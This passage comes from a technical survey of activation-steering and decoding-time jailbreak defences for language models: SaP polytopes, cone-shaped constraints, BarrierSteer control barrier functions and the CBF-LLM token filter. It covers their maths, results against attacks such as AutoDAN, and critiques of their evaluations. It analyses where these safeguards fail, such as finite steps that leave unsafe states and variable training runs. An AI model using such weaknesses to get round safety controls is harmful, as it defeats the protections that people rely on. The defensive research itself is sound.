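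The paper's main text describes taking features from the end of a sentence, where the hidden state summarises a complete statement, but its appendices describe taking them from every token for HarmBench. This matters because steering happens at every token. Planes trained only on finished sentences would have to classify unfinished ones, which can be more ambiguous. For example, "The best way to poison" could continue with "a neighbour" or "a rat". Training on every token removes that mismatch but brings back the labelling problem described earlier, because harmless tokens in a harmful answer are also labelled "unsafe".

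### The Convex Polytope Machine

To find the planes, Chen and colleagues use a loss function from Kantchelian, Tschantz and colleagues, in *Large-Margin Convex Polytope Machine*, who designed it for large sorting tasks such as detecting malicious web addresses. It puts one class inside a polytope and the other outside. With safe examples inside, the loss is

L = Σ_safe Σₖ [1 + φₖ·z − ξₖ]₊ + Σ_unsafe [1 − (φₐ·z − ξₐ)]₊ + λ Σₖ ‖φₖ‖²

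where [x]₊ equals x if x is positive and zero otherwise. (Kantchelian and colleagues fold the thresholds into the weights.) The quantity φₖ·z − ξₖ is the example's score on facet k, positive on the unsafe side and negative on the safe side.

The first term applies to the safe examples and includes every facet, since a safe example has to be inside all of them. A safe example adds nothing to this term only if its score is −1 or lower on each facet. An example that is inside but too close to a facet still adds to the loss, which leaves a margin around the boundary.

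For each unsafe example, the second term involves only the facet with the highest score, labeled a, because violating one facet is enough to make an example unsafe. The term pushes that score up to at least 1. The last term keeps the weights small. Without it, training could meet the margin by multiplying all weights and thresholds by a large number, without moving any plane.

SaP makes the margin adjustable. With a single facet, its loss is that of a linear classifier with a margin, so a linear probe is the simplest case of the method.

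Two features and two facets are enough to show how it works. Let facet A have weights (1, 0) and threshold 2, and let facet B have weights (0.6, 0.8) and threshold 2. Three training examples have these scores:

| Example | Label | Score on A | Score on B | Contribution to the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | safe | −1 | −0.6 | 0 + 0.4 |
| (3, −2) | unsafe | 1 | −1.8 | 0, from A |
| (−1, 4) | unsafe | −3 | 0.6 | 0.4, from B |

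All three examples are on the correct side. The safe example is still too close to B, and the second unsafe example isn't far enough beyond it, so training will adjust B, while only the weight penalty will change A. No single plane could separate these examples, because the safe one lies exactly halfway between the two unsafe ones, and any half-space that contains both ends of a line segment also contains its midpoint.

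Assigning unsafe examples to facets is the difficult part of training. If the assignment were fixed in advance, the problem would split into independent, easily solved tasks, one per facet. But the assignment changes as the facets move, so training is partly a clustering problem and can settle on a poor solution. Kantchelian and colleagues found that plain gradient descent tended to assign most of the outside examples to a few facets and leave the rest unused. They therefore measure the entropy of the assignment, which is zero if one facet gets every example and highest if all facets get equal shares. If the entropy falls below a chosen level, the algorithm assigns the example to the highest-scoring facet among those that would raise it. SaP's training similarly includes a term that rewards balanced use of the facets.

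*Learning convex polytopes with margin* (Gottlieb, Kaufman and colleagues, 2018) gives an efficient algorithm for learning a polytope from data that some polytope with t facets separates perfectly and with a margin. The algorithm needs about t log t half-spaces. Learnability results like this assume that future examples come from the same source as the training data, but an attacker looks for prompts unlike those in the training set. They also assume that a separating polytope exists, and it is unclear whether one exists for hidden states.

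### SafeFlow

SaP corrects hidden states with SafeFlow, which checks the hidden state against the facets at each token. If the state is outside the polytope, SafeFlow moves it in small gradient steps, in the direction that reduces the violation fastest, and the model continues from the new state. LiSeCo could use a formula to move directly to the nearest safe point because it had one plane and no encoder, but there is generally no such formula when there are several facets and an encoder between them and the hidden state.

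We can illustrate the steps with the two facets from the example, leaving out the encoder and assuming that each step reduces the sum of the positive scores. The state (3, 2) scores 1 on A and 1.4 on B, so it violates both. The gradient of the sum is (1, 0) + (0.6, 0.8) = (1.6, 0.8), and a step of size 0.5 against it leads to (2.2, 1.6), which is still unsafe, with scores of 0.2 and 0.6. A second step leads to (1.4, 1.2), which is inside the safe region, with scores of −0.6 and −0.2.

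The total move is about 1.79 long, while the nearest safe point, the corner at (2, 1) where the two facets meet, is 1.41 from the starting point. One step of the loop was therefore not enough to reach the safe region, and two steps moved the point further than necessary. Projecting onto only facet B, the more strongly violated one, would have given (2.16, 0.88), which still violates A by 0.16.

SafeFlow's guarantee is weaker than LiSeCo's even for the learned safe set, because a fixed number of gradient steps may leave the hidden state outside the polytope. The main text of the SaP paper mentions a few steps, but its appendices give 100. More steps make the state more likely to end up inside the polytope but take more compute, since the loop runs for every token.

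### Attacks on three models

Chen and colleagues tested SaP on Llama2-7B, Ministral-8B and Qwen2-1.5B with nine attack methods and five random seeds, and used MMLU to check whether the models kept their knowledge. They report that SaP lowered attack success rates while maintaining performance on standard tasks. Using varied attacks strengthens the evaluation, because a defence that had learned only one style of adversarial prompt would fail on the others.

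On Qwen2-1.5B, however, Adaptive Attack still succeeded every time against SaP. Despite its name, the attack may not have been optimised against the defended model. A defence can have a low average attack success rate over nine attacks and still offer no protection, because an attacker can choose the one that works.

With SaP, Ministral-8B sometimes wrote incoherent text. A judge will usually count gibberish as a failed attack, so part of a fall in the attack success rate can come from damage to the model. MMLU may not reveal this damage, because a multiple-choice answer is only one letter, while coherence over several paragraphs depends on hundreds of corrected tokens. A better test would be to compare the quality of long answers to harmless questions with and without SaP.

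### Accuracy is not the same as steering

The paper also compares the polytope with an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small neural network that can draw boundaries of almost any shape. On Llama2-7B, the MLP classified 97.3% of the examples correctly and the polytope 91.2%, so the polytope made about three times as many errors. The MLP would be the better choice for detection alone. Chen and colleagues steered with both and still conclude that an explicit geometric model of safety is important.

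Detection requires a classifier to be accurate only on hidden states that occur in practice, but steering follows the classifier's gradient away from those states, perhaps into regions with no training data. A flexible network can be very accurate on real examples and still have a gradient that leads to a nearby point where its output flips for no good reason, as happens with adversarial images. This is less likely with a polytope, because its gradient in feature space is always a sum of a few fixed directions, each fitted to many unsafe examples during training.

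This explanation is plausible, but the comparison does not establish it. The two classifiers differ in other ways, such as how steeply their outputs change, and a step size that suits one may be wrong for the other. The accuracy gap also counts against the polytope, because if a curved boundary makes a third as many errors, flat facets on these features are missing some of the structure of harmful text. Tran and colleagues later re-ran SaP to compare it with BarrierSteer, their own system, which uses curved boundaries.

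### What the facets respond to

With SaP, an operator could see which facet a hidden state has violated and perhaps learn what was wrong with the text. To test this, Chen and colleagues trained on BeaverTails, a dataset of questions and answers that sorts harmful answers into 14 categories, such as animal abuse, hate speech and financial crime. The training used only the labels "safe" and "unsafe", but different facets still came to respond to different categories.

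The loss assigns each unsafe example to one facet and rewards an even spread, so some division of the examples among facets was expected. It is more informative that the division partly follows categories people had drawn up, since the facets could have split the examples by length or topic instead. Still, a facet that responds to texts about drugs may detect the subject rather than the harm, in which case it would also respond to a pharmacist's question. Testing the facets on harmless texts about the same subjects would help check this.

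Chen and colleagues also varied the number of facets from 1 to 60. The defence stopped improving at around 20 to 30 facets, and classification accuracy levelled off at around 30 to 40. One plane was therefore not enough on these data, which is consistent with the doubts about LiSeCo's single boundary.

### How many planes, and should they be flat?

In *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification*, Uehara, Imai and colleagues (2026) study these questions with newer models: Qwen2-1.5B and two versions of Qwen3.5-9B, one instruction-tuned and one not. They also use BeaverTails, but mostly train a separate polytope for each category of harm.

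When the planes started in random directions, the best number of planes for Qwen2-1.5B ranged from 5 to 25, depending on the category. Many of these planes were redundant. For discrimination and violence, the number of planes that each unsafe example violated grew along with the total, while accuracy stayed flat. Uehara and colleagues then replaced SaP's encoder with a sparse autoencoder, which is also trained to keep few features active but must reconstruct the original hidden state from them. They grouped the unsafe examples into clusters in this feature space and started one plane from the centre of each cluster.

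The number of planes now fell to two in 10 of the 14 categories on Qwen2-1.5B, and in 12 on each version of Qwen3.5-9B. On each of those versions, one of the other two categories has no result. The table shows some of the results for Qwen2-1.5B, with the number of planes followed by the accuracy.

| Category | Random start | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Child abuse | 5 / 93.1% | 2 / 83.3% |
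| Hate speech | 25 / 85.4% | 2 / 82.8% |
| Drugs and weapons | 10 / 94.0% | 5 / 94.0% |
| Misinformation | 6 / 70.9% | 3 / 69.4% |
| Self-harm | 15 / 92.9% | 2 / 93.3% |
| Terrorism and organised crime | 6 / 89.5% | 2 / 90.5% |

The autoencoder version was more accurate in four of the 14 categories, less accurate in nine and equal in one. Most of the losses were small, but the one on child abuse was large, at ten points. On the instruction-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, accuracy was between about 95% and 99% in every category with a result. On the untuned version it was as low as 81% for unethical but non-violent behaviour and 85% for violence.

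Uehara and colleagues see the convergence to two planes as suggestive evidence that a few linear directions capture each kind of harm. But the way they chose the number weakens this reading. They picked the number of clusters with the best silhouette score, not the number of planes with the highest accuracy. The silhouette score measures how much closer each example is to its own cluster than to the nearest other cluster. It is defined only for two or more clusters, so the procedure can't return a number below two. A low number may just mean that the unsafe examples have no clear clusters.

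Two planes per category seem to be enough even without the autoencoder. In a separate test of which layer to use, Uehara and colleagues trained two planes from a random start. These averaged 97.2% on the final layer of the instruction-tuned Qwen3.5-9B and 89.0% on that of Qwen2-1.5B. The autoencoder version averaged about 97.0% and 86.8% over the categories with results. This assumes that the two tests are comparable.

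Two planes per category is also consistent with the 20 to 40 facets that SaP needed, because SaP covers every kind of harm at once. Uehara and colleagues gave their single model for all 14 categories 36 planes, the sum of the numbers chosen for the separate categories. A complete filter would therefore need about as many planes as SaP.

They also test a different shape, replacing each plane with a cone and counting a hidden state as unsafe if it falls inside any cone. Training adjusts the angle between each cone's axis and its side, and at 90 degrees the cone is a half-space again. When they trained direction and angle together from the start, the angle tended to widen to 90 degrees, so they trained the direction first, then the angle, then both. On the untuned Qwen3.5-9B, this three-step schedule kept accuracy at about 93% or more in every category, whereas with a two-step schedule accuracy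 fell to 53.5% on drug abuse.

In the model for all categories, the cones reached an accuracy of 95.6% and the polytope 94.0%. Uehara and colleagues attribute the difference to scale, because the polytope's weight vectors differed in length by a factor of more than three, while the cone version sets them all to length one. Their cylinder variant supports this explanation. Its weight vectors also had length one, and 27 of its 36 cylinders shrank to a radius of zero, which left little more than pairs of flat planes. It still scored 95.0%, so flat boundaries with a uniform scale account for most of the difference. In separate tests for each category on the instruction-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, with the autoencoder in both cases, the cones did better in five categories, the polytope did better in five, and the two tied in two.

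If cones did turn out to be better, that would weaken the case for a convex safe region. When the harmful region is a convex cone narrower than a half-space, the safe region is everything outside it, so a straight line between two safe points can pass through the cone. The argument from decision processes suggested instead that the safe region is convex.

All of these results come from classifying English text from the same dataset as the training examples. Uehara and colleagues did not steer a model with their planes or cones, and they ran no adversarial attacks. Their only test of a working filter used the polytope on Qwen2-1.5B with 482 prompts. Without a filter, the model blocked 82.4% of the harmful requests and allowed 96.5% of the harmless ones. With the polytope, it blocked only 84.1% of the harmful requests and allowed 89.3% of the harmless ones, even though the polytope's planes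 had classified most categories of BeaverTails with more than 80% accuracy.

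## BarrierSteer: curved boundaries and a correction at each token

Chen and colleagues found that a small neural network classified hidden states more accurately than SaP's polytope, but they preferred flat facets for steering. *BARRIERSTEER* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) uses neural networks, so its barriers can have curved boundaries. It computes each correction with a formula instead of the many gradient steps that SaP takes. The paper first appeared in February 2026, and a revised version, *BarrierSteer*, is in the programme of ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference.

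BarrierSteer works only at the twentieth layer, where it checks the hidden state once per generated token. Its time steps are therefore tokens, whereas LiSeCo's are layers. The constraints in LiSeCo and SaP depend only on the current hidden state, but BarrierSteer's also depends on the previous one, because a CBF limits how fast the barrier's value may fall from one state to the next.

### Training the barriers

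Each barrier is a multilayer perceptron that takes the hidden state and returns one number, which should be positive for safe states. By default there are four of these networks, b₁ to b₄, and a hidden state is in the learned safe set if none of them returns a negative number. For Qwen2-1.5B, the four networks have 23.6 million parameters in total, slightly fewer than the 25.7 million in SaP's encoder and facets, so any advantage over SaP is not due to having more parameters.

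The training loss has two parts:

L = Σ_safe Σₖ [−bₖ(h)]₊ + λ Σ_unsafe [minₖ bₖ(h) + ε]₊

Here [x]₊ has the same meaning as in SaP's loss. The first part penalises a safe example for every barrier that is negative. The second penalises an unsafe example unless at least one barrier is at or below −ε, and λ sets the weight of the unsafe examples.

Suppose the four barriers return 0.3, 0.1, −0.2 and 0.5 for an example. If the example is safe, it adds 0.2 to the loss, and training raises the third barrier. If it is unsafe and ε is 0.5, it adds 0.3λ, and training lowers the third barrier further. SaP's loss also pushes safe examples inside every boundary and unsafe ones outside at least one. But it includes a margin on the safe side and encourages an even division of the unsafe examples among the facets. BarrierSteer's loss does neither, so one network could end up detecting most of the unsafe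 examples.

The argument for SaP's flat facets is also an argument against BarrierSteer's barrier networks. The correction follows the barriers' gradients, but the loss directly constrains only their values at the training examples.

Tran and colleagues drew their main training data from HarmBench's 400 harmful requests, using 320 for training and keeping 80 for the final test. Nine attack methods turned the requests into adversarial prompts, each model answered them, and HarmBench's classifier labelled each answer safe or unsafe. Every token position received the label of its answer, including those in any polite opening. A few hundred requests produced about 2.75 million labelled hidden states per model, though states from the same answer are far from independent. The share labelled unsafe depended on how easily the attacks succeeded, and was 54% for Ministral-8B, 24% for Gemma-2-9B, 15%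 for Qwen2-1.5B and under 4% for Llama-2-7B.

All of these training answers respond to harmful requests, so the safe examples must be mostly refusals and failed attempts, and the unsafe ones answers that complied. A barrier could separate the two by detecting whether the model is refusing. This would work well on harmful requests, where refusing is the right response, but the barrier might classify ordinary helpful answers as unsafe.

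Training BarrierSteer takes little time. Extracting the hidden states for Qwen2-1.5B took 15 to 25 minutes per run on two Nvidia H200 processors, and fitting the barriers took another two to four minutes. For Gemma-2-9B, the largest model, extraction took up to an hour and fitting took up to ten minutes.

### The quadratic program

Let hₜ be the hidden state that the model has just computed for token t, and hₜ₋₁ the state at the previous token, after any correction. The difference u₀ = hₜ − hₜ₋₁ is the movement the model proposes. BarrierSteer looks for the movement u closest to it that satisfies the barrier condition:

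minimise ‖u − u₀‖² subject to ∇bₖ(hₜ)·u + α bₖ(hₜ) ≥ 0 for every k

The corrected state is hₜ₋₁ + u. The gradient ∇bₖ(hₜ) is the direction in which barrier k rises fastest, so ∇bₖ(hₜ)·u estimates how much adding u changes the barrier. If the barrier is negative, the condition requires it to rise by at least α times the size of the violation.

BarrierSteer applies the safety filter described earlier to a very simple system. Tran and colleagues set the drift f to zero and g to the identity, so the controller directly determines how the hidden state moves and needs no model of how the language model produces its next hidden state.

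With one barrier, the safety filter's formula applies. Write a for the gradient ∇b(hₜ) and r for the shortfall, −αb(hₜ) − a·u₀. If r is positive, the corrected state is

h′ₜ = hₜ + (r/‖a‖²) a

With two barriers there is still a formula. It checks whether repairing one condition also repairs the other, and if not, it solves two linear equations for the lengths of two pushes. (The version printed in the appendix writes [x]₊ where the derivation needs the smaller of x and zero. Read literally, it would give a violated barrier no correction.)

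BarrierSteer runs the program only when at least one barrier is negative at hₜ, which means the state has already crossed a boundary. Unlike a classical filter, it doesn't slow down a state that is approaching the boundary from the inside. It still acts before the later layers use the state to choose a token.

### The update in one dimension

In this example, the hidden state is a single number h and the barrier is b(h) = 1 − h, so every value up to 1 is safe. The barrier's gradient is −1 everywhere. The corrected states below are calculated from the quadratic program in the paper's Equation 1, not measured.

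| Previous state | Proposed state | Corrected, α = 0.01 | Corrected, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.496 | 0.1 |
| 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.492 | 0.7 |
| 3.0 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

In the first row, the model moves from a safe state, 0.5, to an unsafe one, 1.4. The barrier at 1.4 is −0.4, so with α = 0.01 the movement may be at most −0.004, and the corrected state is 0.5 − 0.004 = 0.496. LiSeCo would have moved the state 0.4, to the nearest safe point at 1, while BarrierSteer moves it 0.904. BarrierSteer makes the smallest correction that satisfies the barrier condition, which here is larger than the correction needed to make the state safe. When α is small, it approximately cancels the model's last movement along the gradient.

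In the second row, the previous state was already unsafe. The correction brings h down to 1.492, which is still outside the safe set. If the model proposed 1.8 at every token, h would fall by only 0.008 per token and take 63 tokens to reach the safe set. With α = 1, the same state would become safe in one correction, so α determines how quickly the method returns an unsafe state to the safe set. States that start outside the set are likely to be common in practice, because the model reads the whole adversarial prompt before BarrierSteer can make its first correction.

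The third row needs no correction. The proposed state is unsafe, but the model has moved from 3 to 1.8 by itself, faster than the condition requires.

The February version of the paper evaluated the barrier and its gradient at the previous state instead of the current one. With that version and α = 0.01, the first row would give 0.505 and the second 1.495.

### Merging several barriers

Solving the program with many constraints at every token is slow. Tran and colleagues therefore combine the barriers into one, with a formula called Log-Sum-Exp (LSE):

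B(h) = −(1/κ) ln Σₖ exp(−κ bₖ(h))

The lowest barrier contributes the largest term to the sum, so B is close to the minimum of the barriers and gets closer as κ increases. B is smooth, unlike the minimum, so it has a gradient everywhere and the formula for a single barrier applies.

B never exceeds the lowest barrier, so if B is zero or positive, every barrier is too. The price is that B also rejects some states that all the barriers accept. Suppose two barriers both equal 0.05 and κ is 10. Then

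B = −(1/10) ln(2 × exp(−0.5)) = 0.05 − 0.069 ≈ −0.019

and the merged barrier calls the state unsafe. With K barriers, B can be as much as ln(K)/κ below the lowest one. The HarmBench experiments use four barriers and κ = 100, which limits the gap to about 0.014.

Tran and colleagues test two alternatives to LSE. The QP version keeps all the constraints and solves the quadratic program numerically. The Top-2 version keeps only the two most violated barriers and uses the formula for two constraints. They recommend LSE and use it for the main results.

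### The theorem and the finite step

The paper's main theorem shows that if the hidden state is inside the merged safe set, the correction preserves the barrier condition, which keeps the state inside. If the state is outside, the theorem shows that the violation −B shrinks at least as fast as exp(−αt), where each token counts as one unit of time. The violation therefore falls by at least about 1% per token for α = 0.01 and about 63% per token for α = 1.

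The proof assumes that the barriers have continuous gradients and that the optimization problem has a solution. A solution exists whenever the gradient is not zero, but for a neural network, nobody has verified this condition at every hidden state. The proof also assumes that the hidden state moves exactly as the controller specifies. Like the other guarantees in this field, the theorem applies only to the learned safe set.

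The central step of the barrier-function proof assumes that the hidden state moves continuously. At each instant, the controller uses the current gradient to adjust the direction of travel, which keeps the inequality true along the whole path. BarrierSteer instead calculates one gradient and takes one finite step.

This makes little difference with a flat boundary. The gradient is the same everywhere, so the estimated change in the barrier is exact, and the corrected state has a higher barrier value than the previous state whenever the program runs. A system with one flat barrier therefore stays in the safe set if it starts there.

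When the boundary is curved, the condition can accept an unsafe state. Suppose the unsafe region is a disc of radius 1 around the origin, with b = x² + y² − 1. The previous state is (−1.1, 0), just outside the disc, where b is 0.21. The model proposes (0, 0.5), well inside it, where b is −0.75 and the gradient is (0, 1). The proposed movement is (1.1, 0.5), and its upward part of 0.5 counts as progress towards the edge. With α = 0.01 the condition requires only 0.0075, so the program accepts the movement and leaves the state inside the unsafe region. A continuous controller would have stopped it at the edge of the disc. Shapes like this are the reason to use a neural barrier, since a polytope cannot exclude a disc while accepting states all around it, but the finite step is also least reliable for them.

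In an appendix to the revised paper, Tran and colleagues acknowledge that the updated hidden state is not guaranteed to be inside the safe set after one step. They also say the method does not guarantee worst-case safety, because the training data are finite while the range of possible hidden states is vast, and because the later layers can produce unsafe text from a state the barriers classify as safe. In the February version, they had also warned that language models are not true dynamical systems, and that treating them as such ignores attention and the interactions between layers. The theorem is best read as the motivation for a particular correction rule.

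### Static attacks on four models

The main experiment used the 80 held-out HarmBench requests and the same nine attack methods as in training. The attacks were static, meaning their prompts had not been optimised against the defended model.

SaP and ActAdd appeared in earlier sections. Directional Ablation removes the hidden state's component along the difference between the average safe and average unsafe states. ReFT-r1 learns a single direction by training on labelled answers. Circuit Breaker trains small additions to the model's weights so that the hidden states behind harmful answers no longer resemble the original model's. Self-Reminder only adds sentences to the prompt telling the model to be responsible. The table shows attack success rates in per cent, averaged over the nine attacks.

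| Method | Gemma-2-9B | Ministral-8B | Llama-2-7B | Qwen2-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 19.5 | 51.2 | 6.1 | 23.9 |
| Self-Reminder | 12.9 | 20.3 | 3.2 | 9.1 |
| Circuit Breaker | 9.9 | 30.2 | 6.7 | 23.9 |
| ActAdd | 19.0 | 51.3 | 6.5 | 19.1 |
| Directional Ablation | 13.6 | 51.8 | 3.2 | 17.0 |
| ReFT-r1 | 12.3 | 37.6 | 3.4 | 4.2 |
| SaP | 8.0 | 23.9 | 6.9 | 5.4 |
| BarrierSteer | 0.0 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 0.7 |

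BarrierSteer had the lowest rate on every model, and on Ministral-8B its rate was 23 percentage points lower than SaP's. Some of the other averages do not match the paper's results for the individual attacks. For example, SaP's results on Gemma average about 10%, and ReFT-r1's on Llama average 5.8%. These differences do not change which method came first.

SaP did worse here than one might expect from Chen and colleagues' paper. Tran and colleagues attribute this to their stricter split, since some earlier evaluations tested on requests that had also appeared in training. They also varied SaP's weight on violated facets from 1 to 20 on Gemma, and its attack success rate stayed between 8.0% and 8.5%, so a badly chosen weight does not explain the gap. The comparison was less fair to ActAdd, which they ran only at a strength of 1, where it barely affected three of the four models.

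BarrierSteer's results can vary widely between training runs, which the averages don't show. On Ministral, AutoDAN, which searches for fluent jailbreak prompts, succeeded against BarrierSteer an average of 6.5% of the time over five runs, with a standard deviation of 14.53. Five non-negative numbers can have that mean and deviation only if four are zero and the fifth is 32.5, so four of the trained barriers stopped every AutoDAN prompt and the other let almost a third through. An operator deploys only one barrier and would need to test that one before relying on it.

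The paper is also unclear about which correction strength produced the results. It gives α = 0.01 for the main comparison, but the appendix lists the same figures for Gemma, Ministral and Llama under α = 0.1. At α = 0.01, Ministral's attack success rate is 8.57% instead of 0.83%, still well below SaP's.

Two features of the test favour every method trained on these data, including BarrierSteer. The barriers were trained on answers to the same nine kinds of attack used in the test, so the held-out requests test them on new subjects but not on new kinds of attack. The HarmBench classifier that labelled the training answers also scored the final ones. If it misses some type of harmful answer, the barriers are trained to accept that type, and the evaluation counts it as safe. Adaptive attacks, which a later section covers, succeed far more often against some of these models.

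### Speed

On one H200 processor with Qwen2-1.5B, the LSE version of BarrierSteer took 2.40 milliseconds per token to check the barriers and compute the correction, while SaP took 139.97 to 190.67 milliseconds. SaP ran 100 gradient steps for each correction, whereas BarrierSteer needs one forward and one backward pass through its networks.

LSE also adds the least time per token as the number of barriers grows. With smaller networks, going from 4 barriers to 60 raised its time from 1.3 to 8.8 milliseconds per token. Top-2's time rose from 7 to 29 milliseconds, and the QP version's rose from 25 to 275, because the QP version computes a gradient for every barrier and then solves a larger program.

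These measurements used hidden states from harmful answers, which are the most likely to need correction. In ordinary use, many tokens need none. Tran and colleagues therefore also timed whole answers to HarmBench's plain harmful requests. The unmodified model took 35.3 seconds for the set. BarrierSteer took 39.4 seconds, about 12% longer, and SaP took 102.1 seconds, almost three times as long as the unmodified model. The ratio between the two methods is much smaller than the per-token figures suggest, but the practical difference is still large. BarrierSteer should add proportionally less time to bigger language models, since the size of its networks depends only on the length of the hidden state.

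### Fourteen barriers at once

If each kind of harm has its own barrier, an operator can add a barrier for a new harm without retraining the others. To test this, Tran and colleagues trained 14 barriers separately on Qwen2-1.5B, one for each harm category in WildGuardMix, a dataset of safety-related prompts. The categories include copyright, fraud, private information and violence. They tested the barriers on 80 held-out prompts per category, 1,120 in all, with a correction strength of α = 1.

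Without correction, 22.77% of the answers were harmful. The rate fell to 0.86% with all 14 barriers merged by LSE, and to 1.82% with the QP version.

The barriers were much less specialised than their names suggest. Each one, used alone on all 14 categories, reduced the harmful rate to between 2.95% and 6.61%. With only the copyright barrier, harmful answers fell from 255 to 64. At most 80 of the 191 answers that changed can have been about copyright, so at least 111 belonged to other categories. Tran and colleagues write that single barriers "slightly reduce" harm outside their own category, which seems an understatement. Every barrier probably learned some general sign of a model complying with a harmful request. That is good for coverage, but it weakens the case for treating the system as 14 modules that an operator can add and remove one by one.

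Top-2 did worse than any single barrier, with a harmful rate of 10.60%. It always uses the two most violated barriers, so it should have done at least as well as a single barrier chosen without regard to the prompt. Tran and colleagues suggest that it misses interactions among overlapping boundaries. Another possibility is that the barriers have different scales. Multiplying a barrier by ten doesn't change its boundary, or its correction when it acts alone, but it makes its measured violation ten times as large relative to the others. The 14 networks were trained separately with nothing to keep their scales comparable, so Top-2 may simply have picked the networks with the largest outputs.

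The success of LSE should also be re-examined, because it used κ = 0.01 here instead of 100. With 14 barriers, the gap ln(14)/κ is about 264. If all the barriers are equal, each has to be at least 264 for the state to count as safe under the merged barrier. BarrierSteer still acts only when one of the separate barriers turns negative, but the merged barrier may then require a very large correction. If the networks' outputs are usually in single figures, B is near −264, and with α = 1 the controller has to make up the whole amount in one token.

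The harmful rate stayed below 2% for every κ from 0.01 to 0.5, then rose to 4.26% at κ = 1 and 9.02% at κ = 5, where the gap is only about half a unit. Tran and colleagues explain that all 14 categories influence the correction when κ is small, but the worst category dominates when it is large. Lowering κ also strengthens the push, however, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects. The composition test reports only harmful rates, so a push strong enough to spoil the text would look like a success. There is some reason to suspect this, because κ = 1 severely reduced Gemma's MMLU score with four barriers. The QP version has no such gap, so its 1.82% harmful rate is clearer evidence that the barriers can work together.

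### Flat barriers and fixed directions

Tran and colleagues repeated the composition test with linear probes instead of the neural networks, so each category had a single flat boundary. The table gives the harmful rates as percentages.

| How the barriers combine | Neural barriers | Linear barriers |
|---|---|---|
| Top-2 | 10.60 | 12.44 |
| QP | 1.82 | 8.87 |
| LSE, κ = 0.01 | 0.86 | 2.89 |

The neural barriers did better in every row. This is stronger evidence for curved boundaries than better classification accuracy would be, because it comes from the text that the corrected model wrote. But the linear version had only 14 planes, one for each category of harm, which is fewer than SaP or Uehara and colleagues used. The neural barriers were therefore not tested against a well-chosen polytope. How the barriers were combined mattered at least as much as their shape. Linear barriers merged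 by LSE did better than the average single neural barrier, which left 4.74% of the answers harmful.

Tran and colleagues also tested whether BarrierSteer works mainly because it detects when to intervene. On Gemma-2-9B, they kept the learned barrier as a detector but replaced the correction with a fixed one, either the ActAdd vector or Directional Ablation, applied whenever the barrier fired. The attack success rate was 19.5% without a defence, 18.17% with the ActAdd vector, 12.50% with Directional Ablation, and zero with BarrierSteer's own correction.

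Good timing is therefore not enough when the correction is weak, and both fixed corrections were weak even when applied at every token, leaving the rate at 19.0% and 13.6%. Tran and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from a direction that adapts to the current hidden state. But BarrierSteer also adapts the length of the push, while the fixed vector always had the same length. As with LiSeCo, testing equally long pushes in other directions would show whether the direction matters. Another useful test would be to end the answer when the barrier fires, which requires no steering, and count how many attacks fail.

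## CBF-LLM: a barrier on the text instead of the hidden state

Even after BarrierSteer corrects a hidden state, the later layers can turn it into harmful text. A filter can avoid this problem by checking the text itself. Miyaoka and Inoue proposed such a filter in *CBF-LLM* (2024) and developed it further in a November 2025 paper. They treat the text so far as the system's state, whereas Tran and colleagues use the hidden state. Each new token produces a new state, and a separate text classifier supplies the barrier function.

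The filter acts on the model's token probabilities before sampling, so it needs no access to weights or hidden states. An operator can switch it off, replace the classifier, or add another filter without retraining the model. Miyaoka and Inoue give the example of adding a filter that keeps the text readable for children. But each extra filter leaves fewer tokens to choose from.

### One decoding step

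Let x be the text so far and h(x) the classifier's score for it, which is zero or positive for desirable text and negative for undesirable text. The model proposes a probability P(t) for every token t. The filter appends each candidate to the text, runs the classifier on the result, written x ⊕ t, and keeps the candidate only if

h(x ⊕ t) ≥ ρ h(x)

This is the discrete-time barrier condition, with ρ (the earlier 1 − γ) as the fraction of the score that must remain. The filter sets the probability of every other candidate to zero and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. The system then draws the next token from this distribution.

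With ρ = 0, the filter is a blocklist that removes only the tokens that would make the score negative. With ρ = 1, it removes every token that would lower the score. At values in between, it also removes tokens that would lower the score sharply but leave the text on the desirable side. Miyaoka and Inoue want to exclude tokens that give the conversation "a dubious tone" before the text becomes undesirable.

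A larger ρ is stricter only while the score is positive. When the score is negative, ρ = 0 requires the next token to make the text desirable, while ρ = 1 only forbids a further fall. If the user's prompt already has a negative score, ρ = 1 is therefore the slowest setting to make the text desirable, even though it best protects text that already is.

### The smallest change to the probabilities

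Miyaoka and Inoue prove that this filter changes the model's distribution as little as the condition allows. They measure the change from P to a new distribution Q by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(Q‖P) = Σ Q(t) ln(Q(t)/P(t))

The divergence is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. The task is to minimise it while giving no probability to tokens that fail the condition. Rejected tokens then contribute nothing to the sum. For the allowed tokens, a Lagrange multiplier λ enforces the requirement that the probabilities add up to 1, and setting the derivative to zero gives

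ln(Q(t)/P(t)) + 1 + λ = 0

Since λ is the same for every token, so is the ratio Q(t)/P(t). The probabilities must add up to 1, so

Q(t) = P(t)/Z

where Z is the total probability that the model originally gave to the allowed tokens. This is the filter's rule. The divergence is convex in Q, so the solution is a minimum. Substituting it back gives D = ln(1/Z), which means that the size of the change depends only on how much probability the filter removes, and not on how many tokens it removes.

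The rule preserves the relative odds of the allowed tokens. *アドオン型の LLMアライメント* (宮岡 and 井上, 2025), a Japanese paper by the same two researchers, contrasts this with methods that retrain the model to earn a high reward. The ideal solution to that retraining multiplies the probability of each response by a factor that grows with its reward. The filter instead multiplies each token's probability by 0 or 1 before renormalising, so an excellent token gains no advantage over one that barely passes.

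### An example with four tokens

Suppose the text so far, "I liked the film, but the ending was", has a score of 0.5, and the model considers only four next tokens. The probabilities and scores below are invented. The last three columns show the probabilities after filtering.

| Next token | Probability | New score | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.4 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| odd | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.44 | 0 | 0 |
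| long | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0 |
| moving | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.40 | 1 |
| awful | 0.10 | −0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The new score must be at least 0 for ρ = 0, 0.2 for ρ = 0.4, and 0.4 for ρ = 0.8. The blocklist (ρ = 0) removes only "awful". With ρ = 0.4, the filter also removes "odd", the most probable word, although the text would still have a positive score. With ρ = 0.8, only "moving" remains. The divergence from the original distribution rises from 0.11 to 0.69 to 1.61 as ρ increases.

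### Comparison with a blocklist

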